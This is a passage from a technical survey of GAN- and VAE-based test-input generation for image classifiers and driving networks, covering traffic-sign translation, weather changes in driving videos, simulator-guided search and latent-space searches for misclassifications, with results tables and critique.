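Neither method guarantees that the generated image still matches its label. If the rendered and photographic sets each contain equal numbers of "30" and "80" signs, CycleGAN's generator G could turn every rendered "30" into a photographic "80" and the reverse, and F could swap them back. The round trip would be perfect, and the generated images would look right in both sets. Such swaps are probably rare because these generators change colour and texture more readily than shape. Pix2pix is weak on small objects. A 16 × 16 pixel sign fills 0.4% of a 256 × 256 image, so a wrong digit on it adds almost nothing to the average pixel difference.

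### A stop-sign detector in a hot camera

An early use of CycleGAN for testing came from chip design, where engineers call an extreme operating condition a "corner". *Intelligent Corner Synthesis via Cycle-Consistent Generative Adversarial Networks* (Yu and Li, ASP-DAC 2018) turns room-temperature camera images into high-temperature ones. Yu and Li tested a stop-sign detector that reports a sign only if all three of its stages accept it. They estimated its false-alarm rate from three sets of images, and adding generated images brought the estimate much closer to the reference.

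| Test set | False alarms, stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 164,000 high-temperature images (reference) | 14.67% | 6.42% | 5.85% | 5.5 in 10,000 |
| 2,000 high-temperature images | 5.60% | 8.57% | 0% | 0 |
| The same number plus 162,000 generated images | 14.76% | 5.27% | 4.78% | 3.7 in 10,000 |

On the small set, the detector appeared never to raise a false alarm. This is weak evidence, because 8.57% is what 3 out of 35 would give, so few false candidates can have reached the third stage. With the generated images, the estimate was still about a third too low.

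The main weakness is that Yu and Li made their high-temperature reference images with a physical model of the camera. The experiment therefore shows that CycleGAN can imitate a known simulation of heat, but not that the images match those of a hot camera.

*Now You See That* (2026), a study of walking robots, avoids this problem by learning from a real sensor. It trains a CycleGAN on about 200,000 frames from two hours of recording, then uses it to add the sensor's typical flaws to simulated depth images, solely for evaluation. The Fréchet inception distance, which measures how much two sets of images differ in features extracted by a pretrained network, fell from 67.2 to 23.4. But this distance compares whole sets, so it would barely change if an obstacle vanished from a few images.

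### Turning rendered signs into photographs

In 2019 Spata, Horn and Houben applied CycleGAN to GTSRB in *Generation of Natural Traffic Sign Images Using Domain Translation*. They started with official diagrams of the signs, tilted and scaled each one at random, and placed it on a plain coloured background. CycleGAN then turned these prototypes into lifelike photographs. The program that drew each prototype set its class and pose, so both were known.

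When the prototypes had blank backgrounds, the generated scenery depended heavily on the sign class and hardly varied among similar signs, so a classifier could learn to recognise the scenery instead of the sign. Using random background colours largely solved this, because the generator learned to link different colours to different surroundings and lighting. The generator also tended to add flaws to signs from rare classes, so Spata and colleagues balanced the classes in its training set. They left out the mirrored images that CycleGAN normally trains on, because the mirror image of a sign may not be a real sign.

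To judge the results, they trained classifiers on about 19,300 images of one kind and tested them on half of the GTSRB test photographs. The classifiers were a convolutional network and a support vector machine, an older method that here used fixed descriptions of the edges in an image.

| Training images | Support vector machine | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 88.0% | 95.4% |
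| Generated photographs | 79.3% | 87.6% |
| Prototypes | 56.2% | 13.2% |

Translation supplied much of what the prototypes lacked. Compared with real photographs, the largest losses were 15 and 11 percentage points, on round signs with a red border, the category that includes speed limits. These signs differ mainly in small digits or symbols, which translation can easily damage, but the experiment did not establish whether this caused the losses.

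A second experiment is more relevant to test plans, which often need signs for which few photographs exist. Spata and colleagues removed one class from the CycleGAN's training set, generated images of that class, and trained the convolutional network on them in place of the real photographs of that class. The network then recognised 100% of real "no entry for trucks" signs and 98.7% of "slippery road" signs, the same rates as after training on photographs. For "pass right" signs, the rate fell from 93.5% to 81.1%.

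These figures are uncertain because accuracy on some unmodified classes also swung widely, in one case falling from 100% to 27%. Spata and colleagues could not tell whether the generated images or the randomness of training caused this. They also found that the method fails when the missing class looks unlike all the others. The diamond-shaped right-of-way sign is a likely example.

### Finding the bad images among 215,000

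A plain colour often failed to become a convincing background, so the group later reused real ones. CycleGAN turns a photograph of a sign into a cartoon on a nearly plain background, and a program works out the sign's pose. The program replaces the sign with another from the same category in the same pose, and CycleGAN turns the cartoon back into a photograph. The original scenery returns because the generator has stored it in variations of the cartoon's background colour that are too small to see. This is useful here, but it exposes a limit of cycle consistency, since an image can be recovered even if part of its content is invisible in the intermediate version.

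In *Automated Selection of High-Quality Synthetic Images for Data-Driven Machine Learning* (2021), Horn, Janssen and Houben examined 215,000 signs made this way, 5,000 for each GTSRB class. They describe three kinds of failure, none especially frequent. The program sometimes misjudged the pose. The generator sometimes added a symbol or painted over one, which can change the label. In other images, the new sign did not match the light or contrast of its surroundings, so the image was valid but unrealistic.

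They gave every image four scores. Three came from a network trained on real GTSRB photographs, which classified each image many times with a different random selection of its neurons switched off:

- PROB is the highest average probability that the network gave to any class.
- STD is how much the probability of that class varied between runs.
- ACC is the share of runs in which the intended class came first.
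- DISCR is the verdict of the CycleGAN's own discriminator on whether the image is real.

Horn and Janssen then discarded the worst images by each score, trained new classifiers on the rest and tested them on 6,315 real photographs. ACC worked best. A convolutional network trained on only the 5% of images that ACC ranked highest was as accurate as one trained on the full set, while a support vector machine needed the top 40%. ACC is the only one of the four scores that checks the intended class, so wrong or unreadable labels may have done more harm than poor realism. The discriminator is also limited because it specialises in the flaws of the one generator it trained with.

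ACC is much less suitable for choosing test images. It rejects signs that a network trained on GTSRB gets wrong, which are the signs that a test of another GTSRB network is meant to find. It would therefore remove genuine failures along with unreadable images.

### Dirt from a GAN, light from physics

Another way to keep labels correct is to have the GAN generate less of the image. Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues (2024) did this in *Synset Signset Germany*, a dataset of 105,500 generated images, 500 for each of 211 German sign classes. A GAN produces only the dirt, scratches and wear, which are hard to describe by formula. A simulation with known settings produces everything else.

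The process starts with a clean diagram of the sign. A program fades the colours and marks random areas in grey to show where damage should appear. A version of pix2pix, trained on more than 200 worn signs, turns the marked diagram into a realistic worn surface. A renderer places this surface in a 3D scene under one of 327 real lighting environments, with a tree to cast shadows in three quarters of the images. Finally, the program adds camera effects, including lens blur, noise and motion blur, and stores the settings for every image.

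The GAN was trained only on small, randomly rotated patches with shuffled colour channels, so it was unlikely to link a kind of dirt to a class of sign, the way the earlier CycleGAN had linked backgrounds to classes. For the same reason, it cannot reproduce real links, such as dirt that is typical of wild-animal warnings.

Sielemann and colleagues compared Synset with GTSRB and with CATERED, an earlier synthetic dataset from the driving simulator Carla. They trained one network on each dataset and tested each network on all three. For the comparison with GTSRB, they used the 43 classes that it shares with Synset.

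| Trained on | Tested on Synset | Tested on GTSRB | Tested on CATERED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synset | 99.5% | 98.3% | 84.4% |
| GTSRB | 89.4% | 99.9% | 77.1% |
| CATERED | 50.0% | 76.4% | 86.1% |

The network trained on Synset came within 1.6 percentage points of the one trained on GTSRB, although its training set contained no real photographs of complete signs. The network trained on CATERED was 23.5 points behind. Sielemann and colleagues think the GAN's textures probably explain the advantage over CATERED, but the two sets also differ in lighting, camera effects and much else. Training a network on a version of Synset with clean signs would have shown whether the textures were responsible.

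The 89.4% figure matters more for testing. A network that makes almost no errors on real photographs gets about one in ten Synset images wrong. The researchers take this as a sign that Synset is challenging, and it does contain night scenes and strong shadows that GTSRB largely lacks. But some of the errors may come from flaws in the simulation, and accuracy alone cannot distinguish these from errors caused by difficult scenes.

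Sielemann and colleagues also showed how to test a single setting. They generated three datasets with no, medium and strong motion blur, and tested a network trained on GTSRB on each. A formula added the blur after rendering, so the GAN could not change anything else along with it. The network's robustness score, a level of correct classification that a series of statistical tests can certify, fell from 0.90 with no blur to 0.88 with medium blur and 0.84 with strong blur. They also measured which pixels had contributed to each prediction. The sign itself provided 74% of the positive contribution with no blur, 63% with medium blur and 58% with strong blur, so the network relied more on the background as the sign became less clear. They left the other settings for later work.

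They are cautious about using the dataset for tests. They think the gap to real images is small enough for training, but that test data must meet a much stricter requirement because it must also predict how a network will perform on unseen photographs. The simulation also omits retroreflection, so signs in its night scenes do not shine in a car's headlamps as real ones do.

### Changing the weather in driving videos

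*DeepRoad* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) applied translation to whole road scenes, adding snow or heavy rain to sunny highway videos published by the online school Udacity. Earlier tools had drawn lines across the picture for rain or mixed in a grey haze for fog. DeepRoad uses UNIT, which combines VAEs with GANs and includes a cycle-consistency loss. UNIT has an encoder and a decoder for each kind of weather, and all of them share one latent space. The sunny encoder turns a sunny frame into a code, and the snow decoder turns that code into a snowy frame. The snow and rain came from two YouTube videos, 1,000 frames each. Zhang and colleagues removed frames with moving wipers so the generator would not copy them.

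DeepRoad deals with the oracle problem by *metamorphic testing*, which checks how two outputs relate instead of whether each is correct. A road bends the same way in any weather, so the steering angle should stay roughly the same. If τ(x) is the translated version of frame x, the test reports an inconsistency whenever

|DNN(x) − DNN(τ(x))| > ε,

where DNN(x) is the predicted angle and ε is the allowed difference. Zhang and colleagues tested three steering models from a Udacity competition on two videos with 20,826 frames in total.

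| Model | Snow, over 10° | Snow, over 40° | Rain, over 10° | Rain, over 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 11,635 | 10,239 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Chauffeur | 4,839 | 653 | 710 | 71 |
| Rwightman | 334 | 14 | 656 | 0 |

Rwightman was by far the most consistent of the three, although the other two had ranked higher in the competition. Test accuracy on sunny roads again predicted robustness poorly.

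Autumn's results look suspicious. All 5,279 of its inconsistencies in rain exceeded 40 degrees, which would be a violent turn on a highway. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Autumn does poorly because it does not use earlier frames as Chauffeur does. The translation itself may also be a cause, because Autumn first computes how the picture moves from one frame to the next, but UNIT translates each frame separately. If raindrops or snow textures change between frames, Autumn could register the change as motion in the scene.

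The consistency check is valid only if the translation leaves the road unchanged, and Zhang and colleagues judged this only by looking at examples. If the translation bends the edge of the road, a different steering angle may be correct. Snow is a problem for any such method because real snow often covers lane markings. An image that keeps them visible is too easy, but covering them removes information that the original label relied on.

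### Searching a simulator for scenes that fail

DeepRoad changes the weather of existing scenes but cannot move the cars in them. *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations* (Attaoui, Pastore and Briand, 2024) describes DESIGNATE, which can move cars because it starts from a simulator. The system under test is DeepLabV3, a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes. Its score is the *intersection over union* for cars, which is the number of pixels correctly marked as car divided by the number that are car in either the true map or the network's output. The score ranges from 0, when the network misses every car, to 1 for a perfect result.

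The search works as follows:

1. Choose a position and direction for the camera car in AirSim, an open-source driving simulator.
2. Let AirSim produce a label map of the view.
3. Turn the map into a realistic street with Pix2PixHD, a high-resolution successor of pix2pix trained on Cityscapes.
4. Run DeepLabV3 on the street and compute its score from the label map.
5. Measure how different the street is from those already found. The measure is the distance between the features that a pretrained network extracts, so a slight turn of the camera counts for little even though it shifts every pixel.
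6. Combine and alter the best settings to make new ones, favouring low scores and unfamiliar scenes, and repeat.

With 12 settings in each of 100 rounds, a run covers about 1,200 scenes. An archive keeps the scenes that differ enough from one another. A new scene replaces a similar archived one if the new one gives a lower score.

Pix2PixHD sometimes leaves out a car that is on the map, and DeepLabV3 then gets a low score for failing to find a car that is not in the image. Attaoui and colleagues noticed that DeepLabV3 normally does better on the realistic image than on AirSim's own picture of the same view. They therefore discard a scene if its score is more than 0.1 lower on the realistic image than on AirSim's. They also discard scenes with no cars, scenes in which cars fill at least 40% of the image, and positions off the road.

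The filter can miss cases where the GAN removes a car. At least a quarter of DESIGNATE's images scored 0, and such an image passes only if AirSim's picture scored 0.1 or less. In those scenes the network had already missed nearly all the car pixels before translation, so the scores would not show whether the GAN had then removed the car. Attaoui and colleagues did see distant cars disappear when they added the GAN to another test generator. The filter may also discard genuine failures that appear only in the realistic image. Attaoui and colleagues accept that it may not be fully effective.

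The researchers compared DESIGNATE with simpler versions of itself and with two existing methods: TACTIC, which changes the weather in real photographs, and DeepJanus, which searches for pairs of similar scenes where the network handles only one correctly. They then added as many as 900 images from each method to the Cityscapes training set, retrained DeepLabV3 and tested it on 500 real photographs. Before retraining, the network's median score on these photographs was 0.82, and longer training without new images raised it to 0.84.

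| Method | Median score on its images | Median difference between images | Median score on real photographs after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| DESIGNATE | 0.77 | 14.97 | 0.90 |
| Search for low scores only | 0.67 | 12.83 | 0.86 |
| Difference measured by pixels | 0.76 | 12.67 | 0.85 |
| No GAN | 0.84 | 12.90 | 0.86 |
| Random scenes with GAN | 0.85 | 10.99 | 0.85 |
| TACTIC | 0.82 | 10.11 | 0.84 |
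| DeepJanus | 0.74 | 13.21 | 0.87 |
| DeepJanus with GAN | 0.87 | 12.11 | 0.86 |

A low score in the second column can mean good tests or bad images, so the last column is more reliable. DESIGNATE's images improved the network most, by 0.08 over the original and 0.06 over longer training. Adding a GAN did not help by itself. DeepJanus gave slightly better results without one, and random scenes with a GAN did no better than scenes found by search without one. The large gain came only when the GAN, the search and the feature-based measure of difference were combined.

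TACTIC did not check the content of its generated images, and the cars vanished from those showing rain and daytime snow. DeepLabV3's median score on these images was 0.10. The summary figure of 0.82 seems to exclude them, since 95% of the scores behind it are 0.69 or higher.

A second case gives stronger evidence for realism. Attaoui and colleagues built a rough simulator of Mars and tested a network that recognises rocks, sand and bedrock. On plain simulator images, the search found scenes where the network's median score was 0.32, much lower than the 0.49 with the GAN. But retraining on the plain images raised the median score on real Mars photographs only from 0.44 to 0.46, while longer training alone raised it to 0.47 and retraining on DESIGNATE's images raised it to 0.53. The simulator's lack of realism probably caused many of the failures on plain images.

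DESIGNATE's GAN and the network under test were both trained on Cityscapes. The search can therefore find unusual arrangements of cars and buildings, but the colors, lighting and weather will resemble those in the network's training images, so generating a night street would require another training set.

### Keeping the content in place

*Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation* (Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2024) lists unintended changes that image translation can make: objects that vanish or appear, colours that bleed into their surroundings, and wrong textures. The paper compares pix2pix, which received label maps, with CycleGAN, which received simulator images. Both methods brought a lane-keeping network's errors closer to those on real images, but only a well-trained CycleGAN did so for a vehicle detector. This may be because distant cars are smaller and more complex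 in shape than lanes.

They also checked whether common measures of image quality predict how much the tested network's behaviour on translated images differs from its behaviour on real ones. Measures for single images were inconsistent, and some correlated in the wrong direction. The most dependable was a measure they built, which runs a segmentation network on the translated image and checks only whether the class that matters for the task, vehicles or road, is still there. Its correlation with the tested network's prediction error ranged from 0.15 to 0.57, so the measure helps to rank generators but is too weak for approving individual images.

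Other researchers build such a check into the generator's training. *Sim2real Image Translation Enables Viewpoint-Robust Policies from Fixed-Camera Datasets* (2026) describes two examples from robotics. RetinaGAN requires an object detector to give consistent results before and after translation, and GraspGAN makes its generator reproduce the simulator's label map alongside the image. *DRHeC* (2026) adds a penalty to CycleGAN for changing a robot's outline. Both 2026 papers still present GANs as competitive with diffusion models for translation without matched pairs.

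Including a detector in the training loop trains the generator to avoid images on which that detector's output changes. If the system under test resembles the detector, the generator will tend to avoid images that would expose a fault. A label map from the simulator does not have this problem, because it does not depend on what any detector recognises.

With enough matched pairs, a tester may not need a discriminator. *A Low-Cost, Open Platform for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a miniature car with an exact simulated copy of its track. Its developers used 2,559 matched pairs of simulated and real images to train a plain network to translate simulated images into realistic ones, minimising only the pixel-by-pixel difference from the real images. A driving network trained on real images then steered through the simulation. Its average distance from the ideal route was 28.0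 centimetres with the simulator's own images and 13.1 centimetres with the translated ones, which was also better than with pix2pix. Training without a discriminator rewards the translator less for inventing sharp detail. But the method needs a real photograph to match each simulated view, which is feasible on a small indoor track and much harder on public roads.

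## Experiments that search a generator's latent space for failures

A label map or a simulator lets the tester decide what an image contains. Other test input generators need neither. They search a generator's latent space for codes whose images the system under test gets wrong, and the tester works out afterwards what those images have in common. Most of them use some version of this loop:

1. Choose a latent code z and a class c. With a conditional generator, the tester simply sets c. Otherwise, the program encodes a labelled photograph, and c is the photograph's label.
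2. Change the code slightly.
3. Generate the image that belongs to the new code.
4. Run the system under test on it and record the probability of c.
5. Keep the change if that probability fell. Repeat until another class scores higher or the time runs out.

The label comes from step 1, so nobody has to label the images. But the loop doesn't check that the generated images still show class c. The probability the system assigns to c falls both when it misclassifies a good image of c and when the image no longer shows c, so the search collects both kinds of image.

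In *SINVAD*, Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2020) showed why changing latent codes is better than changing pixels. They set a target for "surprise", a measure of how far the activity inside a digit classifier departs from its activity on the training images. A program then tried to reach the target by adjusting either an image's pixels or its VAE code, one number at a time. Adjusting pixels produced an image that had no overall structure and looked like static, while adjusting the code reached the same level of surprise with an image that looked like a digit.

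### Genetic search and gradient search

SINVAD's main search is a genetic algorithm, which *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike* sets out in detail. The program encodes a photograph i₀ and makes a population of codes by adding random noise to the result. In each generation it joins the first part of one code to the last part of another, adds a little more noise and resets some of the numbers to their original values. It then scores every image i, and lower scores are better:

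f(i) = ∞ if the classifier gives i the same class as i₀, and |E(i) − E(i₀)| otherwise.

E(i) is the latent code of the image. The infinite score rules out any image whose class has not changed, and among the rest, codes closer to the photograph's score better. The search therefore ends just across the *decision boundary*, where two classes have equal probability. For digits, the two highest probabilities differed by an average of 0.06 on SINVAD's images and almost 1 on real test images. Human ratings have confirmed that many of SINVAD's images are also ambiguous to people.

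A genetic algorithm needs only the classifier's outputs, while a gradient search also needs the classifier's weights but uses far fewer trials. One backward pass through the classifier and the generator gives the slope of the error for every latent number, and the program moves each number in the direction that increases the error. Without gradients, the program would have to alter the numbers one by one to estimate the same slopes, which takes 400 extra images per step for SINVAD's digit codes.

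*Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026) compares two ways of finding which of a face generator's 9,088 adjustable numbers most influence a classifier's score. Using gradients averaged over ten noisy copies of the latent code took 5.8 seconds, while altering each number in turn took 139.5 seconds. Changing the numbers chosen with gradients also lowered the score more, by 0.58 on average, compared with 0.06 for the slower method.

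Searching is not always better than drawing codes at random. *Manifold-based Test Generation for Image Classifiers* (Byun, Vijayakumar and colleagues, 2020) compared the two methods using a conditional VAE. The search used a particle swarm, in which many candidate codes move through the latent space together, each steering towards the best positions found so far. A code scored well if the classifier was uncertain about its image and the code lay near the centre of the latent space, where images tend to be realistic. Each method ran until it had 1,000 apparent failures, and people then judged which were valid and correctly labelled.

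| Images and method | Images generated | Time | Valid among 1,000 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, swarm search | 3,324 | 17 min 50 s | 310 |
| Digits, random codes | 300,256 | 5 min 42 s | 663 |
| Clothing, swarm search | 3,617 | 23 min 13 s | 542 |
| Clothing, random codes | 12,128 | 6 min 57 s | 687 |

For digits, the search needed one-ninetieth as many images as random sampling. It still took three times as long, because measuring uncertainty requires running the classifier many times on each image. It also produced fewer than half as many valid failures. Byun and colleagues concluded that random sampling was the better method, at least with this way of scoring codes.

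### A search for misread traffic signs

Speth and colleagues eliminated most of the search time by using gradients, and applied the method to the traffic signs in GTSRB. Their generator is a conditional VAE with 16 latent variables, trained on 39,209 photographs in about 50 minutes on one graphics card. The decoder receives the sign's class as a separate input, so the latent variables should describe properties that signs of any class can have, such as brightness, blur and size.

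For a test of class c, the program first draws each of the 16 numbers in z at random between −1 and 1. It then looks for a change δ, starting from zero. In each of 20 steps it generates the image for z + δ and class c, runs the classifier and updates

δ ← clip(δ + 0.05 × sign(∇L), −ε, ε).

L is the classifier's loss, which rises as the classifier's answer moves away from c, and ∇L is the gradient of L with respect to the latent numbers. The sign function keeps only the direction of change for each number, so every number moves by 0.05 per step. Clipping keeps each number within ε of its starting value, with ε = 0.5 in the main experiment. This procedure is called *projected gradient descent*, although here it increases the loss.

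With these settings, every latent number stays between −1.5 and 1.5. About 87% of values from a standard normal distribution fall in that range, so no single number is extreme. The total change can still be large, because if all 16 numbers move by 0.5, the code moves 2 units, about 60% of the typical distance between two random starting codes. The final image may therefore look quite different from the starting one, and its label is correct only if the decoder produces images of class c throughout the region.

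Speth and colleagues generated 2,000 tests for each of the 43 classes in about seven minutes. A convolutional network with 89.1% accuracy on real test photographs failed on 75.9% of the tests from the search and 7.8% of images from random codes. A stronger classifier, with 98.9% accuracy and a component that learns to straighten and centre the sign, failed on 44.2% of the search tests and 1.7% of the random-code images.

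The failure rate depends heavily on how far the search may go and where it starts. These are the results for the weaker classifier after 20 steps:

| Range of starting values | No search | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.75 | ε = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zero | 0% | 32.6% | 65.1% | 83.7% | 86.0% |
| −1 to 1 | 7.9% | 48.3% | 75.9% | 87.1% | 90.8% |
| −2 to 2 | 32.8% | 71.7% | 89.5% | 95.2% | 96.6% |

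When all the starting values were zero, each class had only one starting image, and the classifier recognised all 43. The search turned 14 of them into failures with a bound of 0.25 and 37 with a bound of 1.0. With starting values between −2 and 2, a third of the images failed without any search. Speth and colleagues note that codes far from the centre can decode into unrealistic images, so the generator may have caused some of those failures.

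A 76% failure rate therefore measures how often the search can reach a failure from a random starting point. It doesn't estimate how often the classifier fails on the road or on the generator's images in general. The differences between classes are more informative, because the settings were the same for every class.

| Sign | Training images | Tests that failed |
|---|---|---|
| No entry | 1,110 | 2.6% |
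| Stop | 780 | 15.8% |
| Right of way (diamond) | 2,100 | 26.3% |
| Give way | 2,160 | 32.4% |
| No passing | 1,470 | 41.8% |
| Speed limit 30 | 2,220 | 84.9% |
| Speed limit 50 | 2,250 | 88.6% |
| Bicycles crossing | 270 | 99.9% |

Classes with few training images tended to fail more often, but the number of images does not explain the whole pattern. The four most resistant signs each have a shape or design that no other sign shares. Speth and colleagues attribute the resistance of "no entry" and "stop" to this distinctiveness, since both were designed to stand out. The eight speed limits, which differ only in their digits, each failed in at least 84.9% of tests, even though "30" and "50" have more training images than any other class.

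Speed-limit signs may fail this often because either the classifier or the generator handles digits badly. A VAE with 16 latent numbers produces blurry images, in which a "30" may be unreadable or look like an "80". Speth and colleagues do not report having people check the images, so the results cannot separate the two causes. The starting images were probably fine, since the stronger classifier named the intended class on 98.3% of images from random codes. But this does not show that the images at the end of the search are readable, because the search moves towards codes where recognition fails.

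If 31% of the failures from a search and 66% of those from random codes were valid, as Byun and colleagues found for digits, Speth's 86,000 tests would contain about 20,000 valid failures, compared with about 4,500 for the same number of random images. But somebody would have to inspect 65,000 apparent failures to find them. At the 1.7 seconds per image that Byun and colleagues needed for digits, this would take 31 hours, compared with seven minutes of computing, and each hour would yield about half as many valid failures as an hour spent inspecting failures from random images.

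The method also requires a generator that can produce usable images for the task. Speth and colleagues tried CIFAR100, which contains small photographs in 100 classes, but gave up testing a classifier on the VAE's images because they were too blurred. Byun and colleagues had the same trouble with the ten-class version, CIFAR10. For SINVAD, Kang and colleagues measured the effect on a classifier by passing small ImageNet photographs through a VAE without any search. The classifier's accuracy fell from 67.4% to 32.6% with a simple VAE and to 59.5% with a much larger one, so compression alone would cause many of the "failures" on such images.

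### Planted faults

Engineers cannot tell from a valid failure alone what is wrong with the network, so Speth and colleagues group the latent codes of the failed tests with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense clusters and leaves out isolated points. Decoding the centre of a cluster into an image should show what its members have in common.

To test whether the clusters reveal real faults, the researchers planted one. They used a rule that affected 10% of the training set to give wrong labels to images with bright borders, then retrained the classifier. Its accuracy on real test photographs fell from 89.1% to 80.8%. They also averaged the latent codes of random bright-bordered images to get a reference point for the fault. They measured a cluster's distance from this point as the largest difference in any of the 16 latent numbers.

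On "no passing" signs, the faulty classifier had a cluster of 385 failures at a distance of 0.41, and the cluster's central image had bright surroundings. The original classifier had three clusters, all at distances above 1.09. The method thus identified a cause that could not be inferred from the accuracy figure.

However, the experiment was easy. Speth and colleagues chose brightness because the VAE encoded it and clusters related to brightness had already appeared for the original classifier. They acknowledge that the method cannot find a fault whose cause the VAE does not encode. The search also made only a modest difference. With a stronger version of the fault, about 1,000 of 2,000 random "no passing" images had bright borders, compared with about 1,200 of the 2,000 from the search.

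Kang and colleagues planted a different fault to test SINVAD. They swapped some labels between two classes that classifiers rarely confuse, such as 0 and 1, and trained a network on the altered data. They then repeatedly tried to turn an image of one class into one that the network assigned to the other, and recorded how often the search succeeded. With up to 10% of the labels mixed, the success rate correlated at 0.88 with the amount of mixing, compared with 0.53 for the error rate on real test images. For small ImageNet photographs, the figures were 0.83 and 0.45. When more than a fifth of the labels were wrong, both measures closely tracked the amount of mixing.

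The search is therefore a sensitive way to detect mild labelling errors, but the tester needs a baseline, because some pairs, such as 4 and 9, are easy to confuse even with clean labels. Kang and colleagues subtracted the success rate for a network trained on clean data, but a tester who suspects bad labels will not have that rate.

The widest range of planted faults comes from Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2021), in *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks*. They worked with photographs of 512 × 512 pixels from ImageNet and used BigGAN, a large conditional GAN with 18 layers. Early layers in such a generator mostly determine the objects and their arrangement, and later ones determine edges and colours. Instead of changing only the code that enters the generator, Dunn and colleagues add a small adjustment to the output of every neuron in the first six layers. A gradient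 search changes these adjustments, starting from zero, to reduce

L = max over y ≠ t of f_y(x) − f_t(x) + m.

Here f_y(x) is the classifier's confidence in class y, t is the wrong class that the tester wants the classifier to predict, and m is a margin. The search stops when L falls below zero, which means that the classifier's confidence in t exceeds its confidence in every other class by more than m. One test takes about 48 seconds. The adjustments are small enough that the image usually keeps its original class, and in an earlier study people judged that about 80% of such images had kept their label.

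Each planted fault made a network distinguish two similar classes by an irrelevant feature. Dunn and colleagues generated 100 tests in each direction and looked for the feature in the results. For example, a test revealed the fault if the network's label changed from palace to castle when clouds appeared in the sky. The table shows six of the eight faults.

| Planted rule | Tests that revealed it, starting from the first class | Starting from the second class |
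|---|---|---|
| Alp if colours are strong, volcano if weak | 94% | 88% |
| Palace if the sky is clear, castle if cloudy | 67% | 73% |
| Wolf if on snow, husky if on grass | 68% | 36% |
| Orange if leaves are present, lemon if not | 69% | 11% |
| Coffee mug if the handle is on the right, cup if on the left | 15% | 16% |
| Screwdriver if it slopes down, ballpoint pen if up | 21% | 9% |

The search found these faults without any hint about what to look for. Small changes to a few pixels cannot bring clouds into a sky, and a fixed set of edits such as fog or rotation would reveal the faults only if the tester had thought of the right one. The low rates also show how much the search depends on the generator. Dunn and colleagues suspect that BigGAN rarely generates lemons surrounded by leaves, so the search could seldom add leaves.

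Dunn and colleagues judged the images themselves, knowing which fault they were looking for. A rate of 94% is convincing anyway, but 9% or 15% is harder to interpret, because a cup's handle might change sides that often in tests of a network without the fault. Only a comparison with such a network would show whether it does.

They then tested EfficientNet-B4, one of the most accurate ImageNet classifiers of the time, and found at least 200 failures for every pair of classes. None followed a simple rule like the planted ones. The researchers think that real networks rely mostly on features people have no names for. If so, a tester may collect many failures without being able to say what they have in common.

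To show that these were new faults, Dunn and colleagues ran the tests on two networks that other researchers had trained to resist small pixel changes. These correctly classified 56% and 53% of the pixel-edited images that EfficientNet had misclassified, but only 27% and 24% of the images from the GAN. Part of the gap arises because some GAN images no longer show their labelled class. If a fifth of them don't, 27% correct overall corresponds to at most 34% on the rest, still well below 56%. The GAN images also differ much more from their starting points than the pixel-edited ones do, so they may be harder for any network. The result shows that resistance to pixel changes does not carry over to these tests, but it does not establish that the underlying faults are different.

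Dunn and colleagues also argue that test images need not be realistic. If a network recognises an artificial-looking palace and then calls it a castle when clouds appear, it is using the wrong feature. Kang and colleagues argue instead that a test's value depends on its realism. Unrealistic images work well for finding out what a network relies on, because the two images being compared have the same flaws. They work less well for deciding whether a car will misread a sign, because the fault may appear only in pictures that no camera would record.

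### Mixing the codes of two classes

The searches in SINVAD and Speth's method can end in any wrong class. In *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing*, Weissl, Abdellatif and colleagues (2025) present Mimicry, which searches towards a chosen class. It uses StyleGAN, a GAN that first converts its random input z into an intermediate code w, with a separate part for each layer of the generator. In the version they describe, the first three parts mainly control shape and perspective, the next four control texture and finer structure, and the rest control colour.

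Mimicry generates an image of the starting class and checks that the system under test recognises it. It then generates an image of whichever class the system ranked second. If a "5" scores highest as a 5 and next highest as a 6, the second image is a 6. The program mixes the two codes layer by layer,

w′ₗ = κₗ w₀,ₗ + (1 − κₗ) w₁,ₗ,

where w₀ and w₁ are the two codes, l is the layer and κₗ is a weight for that layer. It can therefore take most of the shape from one image and the texture from the other. A genetic algorithm looks for weights that minimise |p₀ − p₁| / (p₀ + p₁), where p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities of the two classes. The value is zero on the boundary between them. A second objective rewards weights that differ from those already tried.

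Weissl and colleagues compared Mimicry with SINVAD on five datasets. They measured how often each method's search strayed so far that the starting class was no longer among the system's top two answers. Mimicry's rate was at most 1% on four datasets and 7% on ImageNet. SINVAD's rose from 1% on digits to 30% on CIFAR10 and 59% on ImageNet, where it mostly blurred the photographs. Mimicry was much slower. On the smaller datasets it took about 80 seconds per image, compared with 3 to 5 for SINVAD, and on ImageNet it took 413 seconds, compared with 8.

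An image halfway between a 5 and a 6 may have no correct label. People recognised some class in 71% to 97% of Mimicry's images, depending on the dataset, but the original class in only 19% to 47%. Such images show where a network's boundary between two classes lies, and a tester can compare that boundary with human judgement. Without that comparison, a changed prediction on such an image does not count as a true misclassification.

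*Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (Duan, Dwyer and Yang, 2026) replaces the step-by-step search with a single jump to save time. Its tool, LATTE, encodes a correctly classified seed image and anchor images from other classes. It divides the line from the seed's code to each anchor's code into ten equal segments, then jumps to a chosen point at most halfway along, because images beyond that are closer to the anchor than to the seed. The generator is a VQ-VAE, a type of autoencoder whose codes consist of entries from a fixed, learned list. LATTE replaces each part of the new code with the nearest entry before decoding, which helps keep the image plausible.

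LATTE does not query the system under test at intermediate steps, so it can generate and check images in large batches. Duan and colleagues limited each method to 10,000 test images.

| System under test | Method | Changed predictions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-4 (digits) | SINVAD | 322 | 11.8 s |
| LeNet-4 (digits) | Mimicry | 2,451 | 38.3 s |
| LeNet-4 (digits) | LATTE | 2,982 | 8.7 s |
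| VGG19 (ImageNet) | SINVAD | 942 | 68.4 s |
| VGG19 (ImageNet) | Mimicry | 5,614 | 214.3 s |
| VGG19 (ImageNet) | LATTE | 6,137 | 53.7 s |

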